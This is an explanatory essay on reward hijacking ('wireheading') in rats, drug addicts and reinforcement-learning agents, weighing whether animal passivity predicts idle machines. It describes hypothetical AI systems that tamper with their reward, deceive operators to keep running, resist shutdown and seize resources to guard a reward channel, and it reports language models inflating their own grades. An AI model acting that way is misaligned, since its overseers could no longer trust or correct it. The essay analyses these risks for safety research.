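# Reward hijacking in animals and machines: do biological limits explain why animals stay passive?

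## What does it mean for an animal or a machine to hijack its reward?

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a rat or a program. A reward is a signal that makes an agent more likely to repeat what it has just done. An animal's reward signal normally follows something good for its body, such as food, while a machine's is a number that a designer ties to some task. An agent hijacks its reward when it obtains the signal directly, without the bodily benefit or achievement that the signal normally tracks.

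Reward hijacking is commonly called wireheading, after experiments in which rats sent electric current into their own brains. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, explains it with a counter inside the agent's head that sets how satisfied the agent is. The agent wireheads when it turns the counter up directly while nothing outside its head improves.

Rats that press a lever for reward may be poor evidence about what a capable machine would do once it controlled its own reward, though people still cite them to predict this. A rat at its lever seems to care about little else, which suggests that the machine would be harmless. But the rat may stay there because it gets full, hungry and tired and does not plan years ahead, and a machine might not have these limits.

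### The 1954 experiment

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. Olds meant to stimulate a midbrain region involved in sleep. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), he placed the first electrode well forward of its target because he was inexperienced.

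Olds gave a rat a brief shock to the brain each time it entered one corner of a box, and the rat kept coming back. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of what followed. Olds could steer the rat to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction. He then starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the shock available halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food.

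Olds and Milner next used a Skinner box, a small cage in which an animal presses a lever and the experimenter counts the presses. The first rat learned to press the lever within minutes and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When Olds turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported the result for a larger group of rats. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press delivered current, and for the next thirty minutes it delivered nothing. Olds and Milner recorded how much of each period a rat spent pressing. A site counted as rewarding if the rat spent more of the time pressing with the current on, punishing if it spent less, and neutral if there was no difference.

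Researchers inferred "reward" from behaviour, so they needed a baseline for comparison. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) provides one. Rats pressed a pedal that delivered no current about 25 times in their first hour, because it sat beneath the only opening they could look out of, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current through a rewarding electrode, they pressed it 200 or more times an hour, even in the first hour.

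Colleagues suggested two other explanations for the lever pressing. The current might merely excite the rat, which would then press the huge lever in its tiny box whatever it was trying to do. Or each shock might leave something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. Olds tested both explanations with a maze that had only brain stimulation at the end. On their first run of the day, long after any aftereffect should have faded, the rats averaged over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. Thrashing about would not produce that improvement, and an itch could explain it only if it lasted overnight.

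The result also conflicted with the leading theory of the time, which held that all reward is relief from some discomfort, because these rats were working to turn a stimulus on. It is harder to say whether they enjoyed it. Norgren notes that psychologists then equated reinforcement with reward, and reward with pleasure, but a rat can work for something without our knowing what it feels. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, describe a rival reading by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, in which the current drives eager anticipation and pursuit more than enjoyment. Reward hijacking requires only that the animal work for the stimulus, whether or not it feels pleasure.

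Researchers still use this method, which they call self-stimulation. In *Assessment of Addictive Behavior in Rats*, a 2026 study, researchers trained rats to press a pedal that stimulated their brains through an electrode, much as Olds did. Newer versions use light instead of electric current. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice learned to press a lever that shone a laser on their dopamine neurons, which are central to reward learning. Control mice, whose neurons lacked the protein that made them respond to light, did not learn to press the lever.

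Popular retellings tend to claim more than Olds did. According to the AISafety.info article, some rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds wrote in a later essay, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, that his rats would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

### Reward as a number

The machine version comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give a small example in which an agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds. The *state* is where everything is at a given moment. An *action* is a step in some direction. The *reward* at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Nobody tells the agent how to move diamonds. It tries actions and shifts towards whatever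 brings higher rewards.

A good move may pay off only later, so the agent does not simply maximise the next number. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one step from now, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each further step of delay. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the immediate reward, so it would never cross a room to reach something valuable. With $\gamma = 1$, every future reward counts in full, and the sum can grow without limit. For values in between, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10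 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A reward a hundred steps further off keeps about 37% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but less than 0.01% when it is 0.9.

The formula contains no term for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A physical process, typically a program on a nearby computer, produces the observed reward. An agent that can influence that process can raise the number without touching a diamond.

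Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built nearly the simplest possible case of reward hijacking. They trained two small language models on tasks that included writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, an outside measure scored each summary, and that score was the reward. In another, the model graded its own summary, and that grade was the reward. When the Llama model graded itself, its reward soon reached about 0.95 out of 1, while the true quality of its summaries was near 0.05. Under outside scoring, its reward and quality were both about 0.20.

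Some of that gap comes from overconfidence rather than hijacking. In a third condition, the models graded themselves but the grade had no effect on reward. They still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade affected reward. Hijacking also doesn't always stop a model from doing the task. The other model, Mistral, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

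Wireheading differs from the more familiar fault of exploiting a badly chosen reward through ordinary actions in the world. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example of each in a game where picking up a key relieves one of the agent's artificial needs. An agent that repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again is gaming the reward. An agent that uses a special action to reset its needs is wireheading, because it changes the quantity from which the program computes reward.

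### Two predictions

On the idle view, an agent that hijacked its reward would do little else and so pose little danger. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an online essay, argues that any machine clever enough to overpower humanity for the sake of its reward could get the same reward far more easily by altering its own code or sensors.

On the seizure view, an agent would hijack its reward and then act on the world to secure and prolong it. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a hypothetical agent that gets its reward by reading a number through a camera, and that learns to hold up a piece of paper with a higher number on it. The agent could always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the available energy.

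That article popularizes an argument from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). The argument starts from the premise that a reward is ambiguous evidence. An agent that receives a large reward may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased its makers, and no observation can prove it wrong.

Much of the disagreement is over whether the agent can keep the hijacked reward once it has it. Africa and Ting prove that if a hijacking action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and the intended task never gives more than some lower amount $r$, then the agent loses at least $1 - r$ in reward for each step it spends on the task, whatever its discount factor. But their proof assumes that the hijacking action is available in every state, which is false if a lever can break or people can switch the machine off.

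Suppose instead that an agent collects a reward of 1 per step and runs a 1% risk, at every step, of losing the supply for good. Its expected return is then $1/(1 - 0.99\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 50, and removing the risk would double it to 100. With $\gamma = 0.5$, removing the risk would raise the return only from 1.98 to 2, so the agent has little reason to guard the supply. An agent's discount factor can therefore determine whether a hijacked reward leaves it idle or gives it a strong motive to act.

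Both views also assume that the agent pursues the signal itself, an assumption some writers reject. The Lebowski essay quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues that a machine built to win chess games would refuse to tamper with its own win counter because that wouldn't win any games.

### Five limits on an animal

*Satiation* is the fall in a reward's value as an agent consumes more of it. The third slice of cake gives less pleasure than the first. Satiation can be specific to one reward, so an animal that has had enough of one thing can still want another. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* recounts how Edmund Rolls was recording from a neuron in a monkey that had eaten its fill of something sweet, and the neuron had stopped responding to the sweet taste. When Rolls pulled a peanut from his pocket, the neuron fired strongly at the sight of it.

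A *homeostatic drive* is a motive that grows as some bodily variable departs from its set point and shrinks as it returns. Thirst after a long run is the everyday case. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a formula in which drive, $D$, is the distance between the body's present state, $H_t$, and its set point, and reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

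$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

In the simplest version, a runner who is five units short of water and drinks three earns a reward of 3. Drinking the next two units earns 2, and drinking more than that earns a negative reward. Such a drive could hold back a hijacked animal in two ways. If the hijacked reward comes from relieving a need, it ends once the need is met. If the reward is endless, hunger or thirst might still make the animal leave it.

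*Fatigue* stops the body while the reward keeps its value. A cyclist may want to reach the summit as much as ever and still have to get off and push. Fatigue can look like satiation from the outside, since the animal slows down and stops in both cases. Olds tried to tell them apart in 1958, when he contrasted rats that pressed to the limit of their endurance with others that seemed to have had enough.

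*Tolerance* means that the same dose has a weaker effect after repeated exposure, as when a morning coffee no longer wakes a regular drinker. It builds up over days, whereas satiation from a meal wears off by the next one. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after the same cue. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this effect faded over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to counteract the drug in advance.

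The last limit is a short *planning horizon*, which means that only consequences in the near future affect an agent's present choice. Someone who loves a warm house may still never have the boiler serviced, either because they care little about next winter (a low discount factor) or because they care a good deal but don't see that a neglected boiler breaks down. A rat that does nothing to protect its lever might have either problem, and we can't tell which from its behaviour at the lever alone.

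### Contingent and non-contingent stimulation

Stimulation is contingent when the animal must act to get it, and non-contingent when it arrives whatever the animal does. The distinction does not depend on who operates the switch. In Olds's first test, the experimenter pressed the button, but the stimulation was contingent because the rat had to walk to a particular corner to get it.

Pallikaras and Shizgal compare self-stimulation in rats with deep-brain stimulation for severe depression. Surgeons treating depression target the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that rats will work especially hard to stimulate. A rat gets a short burst of current each time it presses a lever, whereas a patient usually receives 130 pulses a second continuously, without doing anything to earn them.

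A rat that must press once a second has little time for anything else, so its apparent indifference to the rest of the world may be partly due to the apparatus. A machine could also have to act repeatedly for its reward, as the self-grading models did when they had to give themselves a high mark every time. But a program could instead fix its reward at the maximum once, which would leave all its later actions free for other things, including protecting that reward.

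## How have the two sides used rats, addicts and other animals as evidence?

Both sides argue from animals and drug users, and sometimes from the same cases. A heroin addict could illustrate either view, depending on whether the writer emphasizes that he has lost interest in his job or that he robs his parents.

### Arguments for idleness

The best-known statement of the idle view is a half-joking tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. He wrote that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, would never take on work "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after *The Big Lebowski*, a film about a contented idler.

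*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, contrasts it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of amassing paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. If Bach is right, the machine would see how much work this involves and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips. The post compares the result to a man who sits on a beach all day sipping piña coladas.

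Animals avoid needless effort because it uses energy. A reinforcement learner maximises a return that has no term for effort, so maximising it doesn't favour the easy route unless hard work lowers the reward. If the hard route ends in a slightly larger or safer reward, maximising return favours that route instead. If "harder" means slower or more likely to fail, Bach's principle is more plausible, since a machine that can hijack its reward quickly should do so before trying anything else. But it might then turn to the harder job of keeping the reward.

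The blog post also quotes Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which clever machines consider whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it. One kind plays stupid so that people will leave it in peace. Lem's machine is lazy, but it also deceives people to protect its leisure, which is a small step towards the seizure view.

Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), argues from a longer list of cases. He begins with Olds's rats, which he says lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and died early. He counts drug use as the human equivalent, then widens the definition to include counterfeit money, cheating in exams, paid-for product reviews, fake brand-name goods and sex with contraception. He writes that these share "the absence of productive behaviour". A counterfeiter, for example, gets money without making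 anything other people want.

But a counterfeiter stays active, since he has to find paper, a press and people who will accept his notes, and a student who breaks into the school's computers to change a grade may work harder than one who studies. Yampolskiy adds that most of these people do significant harm, and his list of the ways a machine's wireheading could be dangerous includes killing humans to protect the reward channel. His cases show that people who hijack a reward stop doing what it was meant to encourage, which both views predict.

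Yampolskiy also describes a machine that went idle. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could rewrite the rules it used to evaluate its own work. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to score making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and a program that does nothing makes no errors. Eurisko had no hunger or fatigue, so a machine can go idle without an animal's limits. But its new rule rewarded inactivity itself, so Eurisko doesn't show that an agent would go idle if its reward depended on a continuing supply.

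The fear that easy pleasure leads to idleness is much older than Olds's experiments on rats. In The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), the historian Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg trace it to Victorian Britain. The biologist Ray Lankester was struck by *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle that starts life with a segmented body and a distinct head. Once it attaches to a host, it turns into a headless blob that lives off the host's food. Lankester wondered whether industrial comfort was turning people into "intellectual barnacles". Between the world wars, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave the same warning, pointing out that the barnacle's ancestors had heads.

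In 1961, after Olds's work, J. C. Lilly, who put electrodes into the brains of monkeys and dolphins, reported that a boisterous monkey had grown overweight because it spent its time pulling a lever for stimulation. In 1964 Lem compared Olds's rats with people absorbed in cinema, pornography and Disneyland, and suggested that whole civilisations might retreat into virtual pleasures. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent told a 1971 conference on extraterrestrial life that civilisations turn inward to meditation and intoxication instead of expanding into space, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* argues from rats and drugs that people might in the future withdraw from work and everything else outside themselves.

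The barnacle is weak evidence. Natural selection removed its head over many generations, and no individual barnacle gave it up for pleasure. The barnacle gets real food from its host, so it has not hijacked a reward. It also lives by taking another animal's resources, so a supporter of the seizure view could cite it too.

Lilly's monkey is a better case because it did hijack its own reward. But it grew fat, so it evidently kept eating, unlike the rats in Yampolskiy's account.

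Another problem for Stent's theory is that evolution favours organisms that avoid faking their own reward signals (Tomasik, 2014). If most members of a civilisation withdrew into pleasure, the few who did not would have more descendants, and those descendants could still spread into space. Stent's theory therefore requires almost everyone in every civilisation to withdraw.

Moynihan and Sandberg conclude from this history that when an idea is old and keeps coming back, we should be more suspicious that it is a preconception rather than a conclusion from evidence. Lankester reached his conclusion about comfort decades before anyone implanted electrodes in rats' brains.

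### Arguments for seizure

In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler points out that a pleasurable state may take effort to maintain. Heroin addicts stimulate their reward circuits directly, but they still need money to buy the drug, and that need can lead to crime and violence.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner develop this comparison in detail in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*. Mir-Montazeri, a doctor on a psychiatric ward, describes a patient called Dave, whose story combines several real ones. Dave starts taking drugs at 14 and becomes homeless. He keeps coming back to his family in tears, asking to sleep on the couch, and each time he disappears after a few days with their money and anything else he can carry.

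The two writers compare addicts' behavior with five goals that Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to share because they help with almost anything else an agent might want. They find that addicts pursue three of the five: gathering resources, improving their technology and protecting their existing goals from change. The third matches only loosely, because addicts probably don't set out to protect their craving, though they spend time with other users, who reinforce it. Addicts don't try to make themselves more intelligent, which is another of Bostrom's five goals.

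Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also explain why addicts lie. An addict needs shelter, money or a prescription from people who want him to stop using drugs and won't help if they think he is still using. This gives him a reason to act as though he wants to stop too, until he has what he needs. A machine that had hijacked its reward could be in the same position if it still needed its operators to keep it running.

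Other supporters of the seizure view cite patients with electrodes in their reward circuits. They say these patients press a button thousands of times an hour and fight anyone who tries to take it away. Moynihan and Sandberg describe similar patients, who got stimulation buttons from the researcher Robert Heath in the 1960s. They report that a journalist later called these patients zombies.

Both descriptions could be true of the same person, who might seem like a zombie while the button works and become fierce when someone tries to take it away. An experimenter who never threatens a rat's supply cannot learn whether the rat would defend it. But the seizure view predicts more than clinging to a button. It predicts that a capable agent would also look for threats before they arrived and gather whatever it needed to deal with them.

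*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to a trained bear. A trainer can teach a bear cub to behave by rewarding it with fish. Once the cub is an adult grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and has no reason to do tricks. Similarly, a machine might do as people ask while it is weak and take control of its reward once it can.

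A related argument is that heroin affects rats much as it affects people, but animals never evolved a defence against it because, until recently, none was clever enough to make it in pure form. A reward system that works well enough in a rat becomes dangerous in a species that can do chemistry. By analogy, a machine's reward system might work well while the machine is about as clever as a dog, and fail once it is clever enough to reach its own reward.

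The bear and heroin examples suggest that we can't predict a strong agent's behaviour from a weak one's, which is a good reason to distrust the rat example. But they are better evidence of how an agent gets hold of a reward than of what it does next. A grizzly that has taken the fish will eat until it is full and wander off. It also gets a real meal, so it has hijacked its reward only from the trainer's point of view. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that a machine would go on to guard its supply, because training pushes it to maximise all its future reward and people might switch it off.

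*Reward button alignment*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which people control an AI by pressing a button that gives it reward. It compares the button to an addictive drug, because a person or animal that has had a few hits will want more. The essay predicts that the AI would try to seize the button and wipe out humanity so that nobody could turn it off. The drug comparison explains why the AI would want the button, but addicts don't try to wipe out humanity, so that part of the prediction needs other support.

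Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, makes the strongest claim for the rat as evidence. He compares Olds's experiment with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent alter what it observes. A reinforcement learner can use the box to raise the reward it observes, much as the rat uses its lever. Hibbard calls this a "precise analogy", but only for agents that have a reward signal.

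He is right that the rat and the machine both raise their reward signal directly. But the comparison leaves out what else each can do. The rat is in a small cage with a lever, while the machine might have internet access and years to plan.

### Why do most people refuse heroin?

Another argument from human behaviour is that an intelligent machine might refuse to hijack its reward in the first place. Most people know that heroin produces intense pleasure, and many could get some, but they don't want to try it.

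Hibbard says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values them now, so he judges that future to be bad. He suggests building machines that work in a similar way, with goals defined in terms of the machine's model of the world instead of a reward signal.

People like Hibbard are a problem for Bach's theorem if we read it as a law about all intelligent agents. People spend years on careers and scientific problems that are far harder than finding a drug dealer.

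However, most people who refuse heroin have never taken it. *Reward button alignment* imagines an AI that has already had its reward many times, so it is more like someone who has used the drug. Some people also refuse because they fear arrest, a reason that a machine nobody could punish would lack. Tyler thinks wireheads are a minority partly because societies take steps against them, including police surveillance.

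Evolution could have made people either more or less resistant to reward hijacking than machines. Tomasik suggests that it favoured brains that avoid fake rewards, in which case people may have a resistance that a newly built machine would lack. Tyler thinks instead that humans are "handicapped" by having evolved, and that engineers could design machines to resist better than we do. Tomasik also suggests that an agent may avoid wireheading either because it is too stupid to know how or because it is clever enough to see that wireheading would defeat its current goals, though he calls this speculative. Neither the idle view nor the seizure view covers a machine that refuses to hijack its reward.

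### The disanalogy argument

The main objection to using animals as evidence for the idle view is that animals may be passive for reasons that don't apply to machines. Moynihan and Sandberg write that a machine that could reward itself might become a "super-junkie", but its bliss might not come with the stupor of a human addict. They quote Bostrom's conjecture that such a machine could devote its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption" to its reward.

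The argument has several steps:

1. Animals that hijack their reward do little else, and in particular do not gather resources or remove threats to their supply.
2. Satiation, bodily needs, fatigue, tolerance and short planning horizons would keep these animals passive even if hijacked reward gave agents in general a motive to seize control.
3. Some capable machines would not have these limits.
4. If limits that a machine lacks would make animals passive anyway, then the animals' passivity is little evidence that the machine would be passive.
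5. So the passivity of animals is little evidence about what those machines would do.

The first premise is a factual claim about experiments. It is false if animals do guard a hijacked reward, in which case the idle view loses its evidence more directly and the rest of the argument is unnecessary.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that biological limits would keep the animals passive anyway. The limits may not all have that effect. Hunger might make a rat leave its lever, which is different from making it passive. Tolerance might make an addict more active, because he needs a larger dose. Yampolskiy also claims that direct brain stimulation produces no tolerance. If he is right, tolerance can't explain why rats at a lever stay passive, though it might still matter for people who take drugs.

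A bare cage might explain the rat's passivity as well as biological limits do. A rat in a Skinner box has no resources to gather and no way to stop the experimenter from unplugging the wire. If the cage is the explanation, the rat is still a poor guide to machines, but because of its surroundings rather than its biology.

As for premise 3, engineers could give a machine limits like an animal's. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention the idea of reducing an AI's computing power as its accumulated reward rises. They got the idea from addicts, whose thinking tends to deteriorate as the addiction progresses. This limits the harm addicts can do, but an AI has no such limit by default.

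A difference between animals and machines weakens the analogy only if it affects the behaviour being compared. Suppose my neighbour's dog never chases the postman, and I conclude that mine won't either. It doesn't matter that her dog is brown and mine is black, because colour has no effect on chasing. But if her dog is chained and mine runs loose, her dog's good behaviour is very weak evidence about mine. A difference defeats an analogy when its effect is so strong that we would expect to see the behaviour whether or not the conclusion were true.

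If biological limits keep animals passive, their passivity is no reason to expect machines without those limits to be idle. But this disanalogy argument can't by itself show that machines would seize anything. Supporters of the seizure view need a separate argument that agents which maximise reward have a motive to seek control.

### How much should a passive rat change our minds?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets us put rough numbers on this. Let $I$ be the idle view, $S$ the seizure view and $E$ the observation that animals with hijacked reward are passive. The rule is:

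$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

The left side is the odds on the idle view after we see the passive animals. The first fraction on the right is the odds before we see them, and the second compares how strongly each view predicts them. If both views predict them equally well, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose we start with even odds and treat the two views as the only possibilities. Suppose also that passive animals have a probability of 0.9 if the idle view is true and 0.1 if the seizure view is true. Then the probability of the idle view rises to

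$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.90$$

With these numbers, the rat is strong evidence that a machine would be idle.

Now suppose that biological limits would probably keep animals passive anyway. Passive animals still have a probability of 0.9 under the idle view, but the probability under the seizure view is now 0.85. The result is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.85} \approx 0.51$$

Seeing the same passive rat now raises our confidence from 50% to only about 51%. Watching a thousand more rats would hardly raise it further, because the same limits would affect all of them.

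These numbers are only illustrations, and in practice we don't know whether the limits are strong enough to keep animals passive. Let $q$ be the probability that they are. The probability of passive animals under the seizure view is then a mixture of the two earlier figures:

$$P(E \mid S) = 0.85q + 0.1(1 - q)$$

If $q$ is 0.5, this comes to 0.475, and the passive rat raises the probability of the idle view to about 65%. If $q$ is 0.8, it comes to 0.70, and the probability rises only to about 56%. How much the animal evidence supports the idle view therefore depends heavily on what experiments show about the effects of the limits.

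The same test applies to the addict who steals. Suppose stealing has a probability of 0.9 under the seizure view and 0.1 under the idle view. If we start again from even odds, an addict who steals raises the probability of the seizure view to 90%. Someone who accepted both this calculation and the first one for the rat, and treated the two pieces of evidence as independent, would be back at 50%, because they would cancel out.

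But an addict's circumstances could explain the stealing. Heroin costs money, each dose wears off, and withdrawal is unpleasant. Even someone who would happily lie on a sofa forever with a free supply might steal under those conditions. If that makes the probability of stealing 0.85 under the idle view, the addict's stealing raises the probability of the seizure view only to about 51%.

A machine might not have to work for its reward the way an addict has to obtain drugs. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that animals have to act on the outside world to reach the inner states they want. An AI with enough access to its own workings could change its own inner state directly.

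Addiction treatment offers some evidence about why addicts steal. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner report that doctors prescribe substitutes such as methadone partly to reduce the crimes that people commit to get illegal drugs. If crime falls when people no longer have to buy heroin, the cost of the drug probably caused much of the crime. This isn't a clean test, though, because taking methadone differs from getting heroin for free. Methadone gives less euphoria than heroin and also stops heroin from having its usual effect.

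Supporters of the seizure view can reply that a machine would also have to maintain its supply of reward. The machine would need electricity and working hardware, and its operators could turn it off. It would resemble an addict more closely if its hijacked reward needed more upkeep.

Better evidence would come from behavior that only one of the views predicts. It would be hard to explain on the idle view why a well-fed, rested animal with a free and plentiful supply still hoarded it or attacked possible threats. An animal that could foresee a threat to its supply and easily prevent it, but did nothing, would count against the seizure view.

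## Are animals with hijacked reward really passive?

The claim that animals with hijacked reward are passive can mean three things. The animal may be inactive, like a drug user in a stupor. It may neglect its other needs, like the hungry rat that stopped halfway to the food in Olds's maze. Or it may fail to protect the source of its reward, for example by letting someone take the lever away.

An animal can be passive in one of these ways but not another. A rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour neglects nearly everything else but is very active. A dog that lies beside its bone all afternoon is inactive but may bite anyone who reaches for the bone.

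The idle view holds only if the agent loses interest in everything besides its reward and, above all, doesn't protect that reward. The agent can still be active, since a machine that spent all its time pressing its own button would be busy but harmless. But a machine that ignored everything except the people who might unplug it could be very dangerous to them.

The seizure view fits with neglect, because an agent that cares only about its reward has no reason to spare anything else. Stupor would count against this view if hijacked reward itself caused it, because an agent in a stupor can't seize anything. But the two views differ mainly on protection.

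### Rats that got the current for free

In most experiments on hijacked reward, the animal must act to receive stimulation, so the results can't show what it would do if the reward kept coming regardless. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing this in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*. They studied whether constant stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that surgeons target in severe depression, would harm healthy rats.

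The experimenters put electrodes into both sides of the brain in sixteen female rats. Four rats served as controls and received no current. The other twelve received 130 pulses a second, day and night, for three to six weeks, regardless of what they did. For each of these rats, the experimenters raised the current in steps until it caused side effects, such as turning in circles or hyperactivity, then set it 50 microamperes below that level. Each rat lived alone in a round cage 40 centimetres across, with unlimited food and water.

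The current made the rats more active. The experimenters filmed them for six hours a day, and an assessor who did not know which rats were which counted how often each crossed from one quarter of its cage to another. On the first day of stimulation, activity averaged 406% of its earlier level. It fell to 169% on the second day and 130% on the last day of monitoring. The first figure has a standard error of 220 percentage points, so a few very restless rats may account for much of it. In a video, one rat freezes and stares for a few seconds when the current comes on, then sniffs intensely and explores its cage.

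When the experimenters switched off the current weeks later, activity dropped to 84–89% of its level on the final day of stimulation. The current may still have been making the rats slightly more active, although a drop that small could be due to chance.

The stimulated rats ate about 25% less than usual for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6% of their weight. They then regained it with the current still on. The oldest group reached its lowest weight after 7 days and was back to its starting weight after 16. The youngest group took 22 days to reach its lowest weight and 25 to recover. The controls gained weight throughout, so the stimulated rats had missed some growth even after recovering. They drank as much water and sugar solution as the controls did.

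Furlanetti and colleagues also gave the rats two standard behavioural tests. One uses a raised, cross-shaped maze with two walled arms and two open arms, and anxious rats tend to avoid the open ones. The other measures how long a rat floats without struggling in a cylinder of water, which researchers treat as a sign of despair. Stimulated rats did about as well as controls on both. Because the experimenters ran the tests before the stimulation began and after it ended, the results show only that the current did no lasting harm on these measures, not how the rats would have behaved with it on.

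These rats did not fall into a stupor, and they neglected their food only mildly and for a few weeks. Furlanetti and colleagues conclude that their results "unambiguously refute" the old idea that the reward from this tract overrides the need to eat. That conclusion is too strong, because their rats could eat without giving up any stimulation. The researchers themselves point out this difference from the older experiments, in which rats had to choose between food and stimulation and some starved.

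### Was the free current rewarding?

The experiment is evidence about hijacked reward only if the current was rewarding, and Furlanetti and colleagues never tested whether their rats would work to receive it.

There are some reasons to think the stimulation was rewarding. The electrodes were in a tract that rats usually work hard to stimulate, and each pulse lasted 100 microseconds, which Pallikaras and Shizgal describe as typical of self-stimulation experiments in rats. The sniffing and exploring also resemble what Olds saw in 1958. After its first shock at one of the most effective sites, a rat would sniff in all the corners of the box and handle whatever was in its path until it stepped on the pedal again.

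The same laboratory later used this searching behaviour to choose the current for each rat. In *Deep brain stimulation of medial forebrain bundle modulates noradrenergic activity*, Duan, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave rats five-second bursts of stimulation and recorded the high-pitched calls that rats make when in a good mood. Rats from a strain prone to depression-like behaviour called more after the bursts than ordinary rats did. This comparison between strains doesn't show that the current improved the mood of ordinary rats like Furlanetti's. Five-second bursts also provide little evidence about the effects of stimulation that lasts for weeks.

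Searching is weak evidence of reward, because a hungry animal also searches, and it would rather not be hungry. Furlanetti and colleagues also turned the current down whenever a rat became hyperactive, which may have made the stimulation less rewarding. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the mid-1960s, reports that the strong reward from stimulating the hypothalamus, a region this tract runs through, came with more general activity.

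A more serious doubt is that electrical stimulation can be rewarding in short bursts but unpleasant when it continues. Olds's essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes sites where an animal would work to turn the current on and then work rapidly to turn it off. Ellman, Ackermann and colleagues (1975) found that sites in the hypothalamus where rats stimulated themselves also reliably produced escape behaviour. When experimenters played back stimulation at the rate animals had earlier chosen for themselves, the animals learned to escape it. This suggests that stimulation may stop being rewarding when someone else controls it.

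Experiments that use light to stimulate neurons suggest that the effect of long stimulation depends on which neurons the light reaches. In *Ventral tegmental area glutamate neurons co-release GABA and promote positive reinforcement*, mice could turn on a light in their brains by entering one compartment and turn it off by leaving. When the light stimulated dopamine neurons, the mice spent more time in that compartment at higher frequencies. When it stimulated a different group of neurons in the same region, the mice darted in and out, apparently to get as many short bursts as they could. In *Nucleus accumbens medium spiny neurons subtypes signal both reward and aversion*, stimulating neurons in another part of the reward system for 60 seconds at a time made mice avoid the place where this happened.

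So constant stimulation can be rewarding, at least when it acts on dopamine neurons and the animal is free to leave. But Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that electric current in the medial forebrain bundle mainly excites other fibres, which are thicker and respond more easily to brief pulses, so we can't assume that Furlanetti's rats felt what the mice with stimulated dopamine neurons felt. The rats probably didn't find the current very unpleasant, since they drank normally and regained their weight, but it might have been close to neutral. Or it might have been rewarding at first and then lost that effect, which would fit the fall in activity over the first few days.

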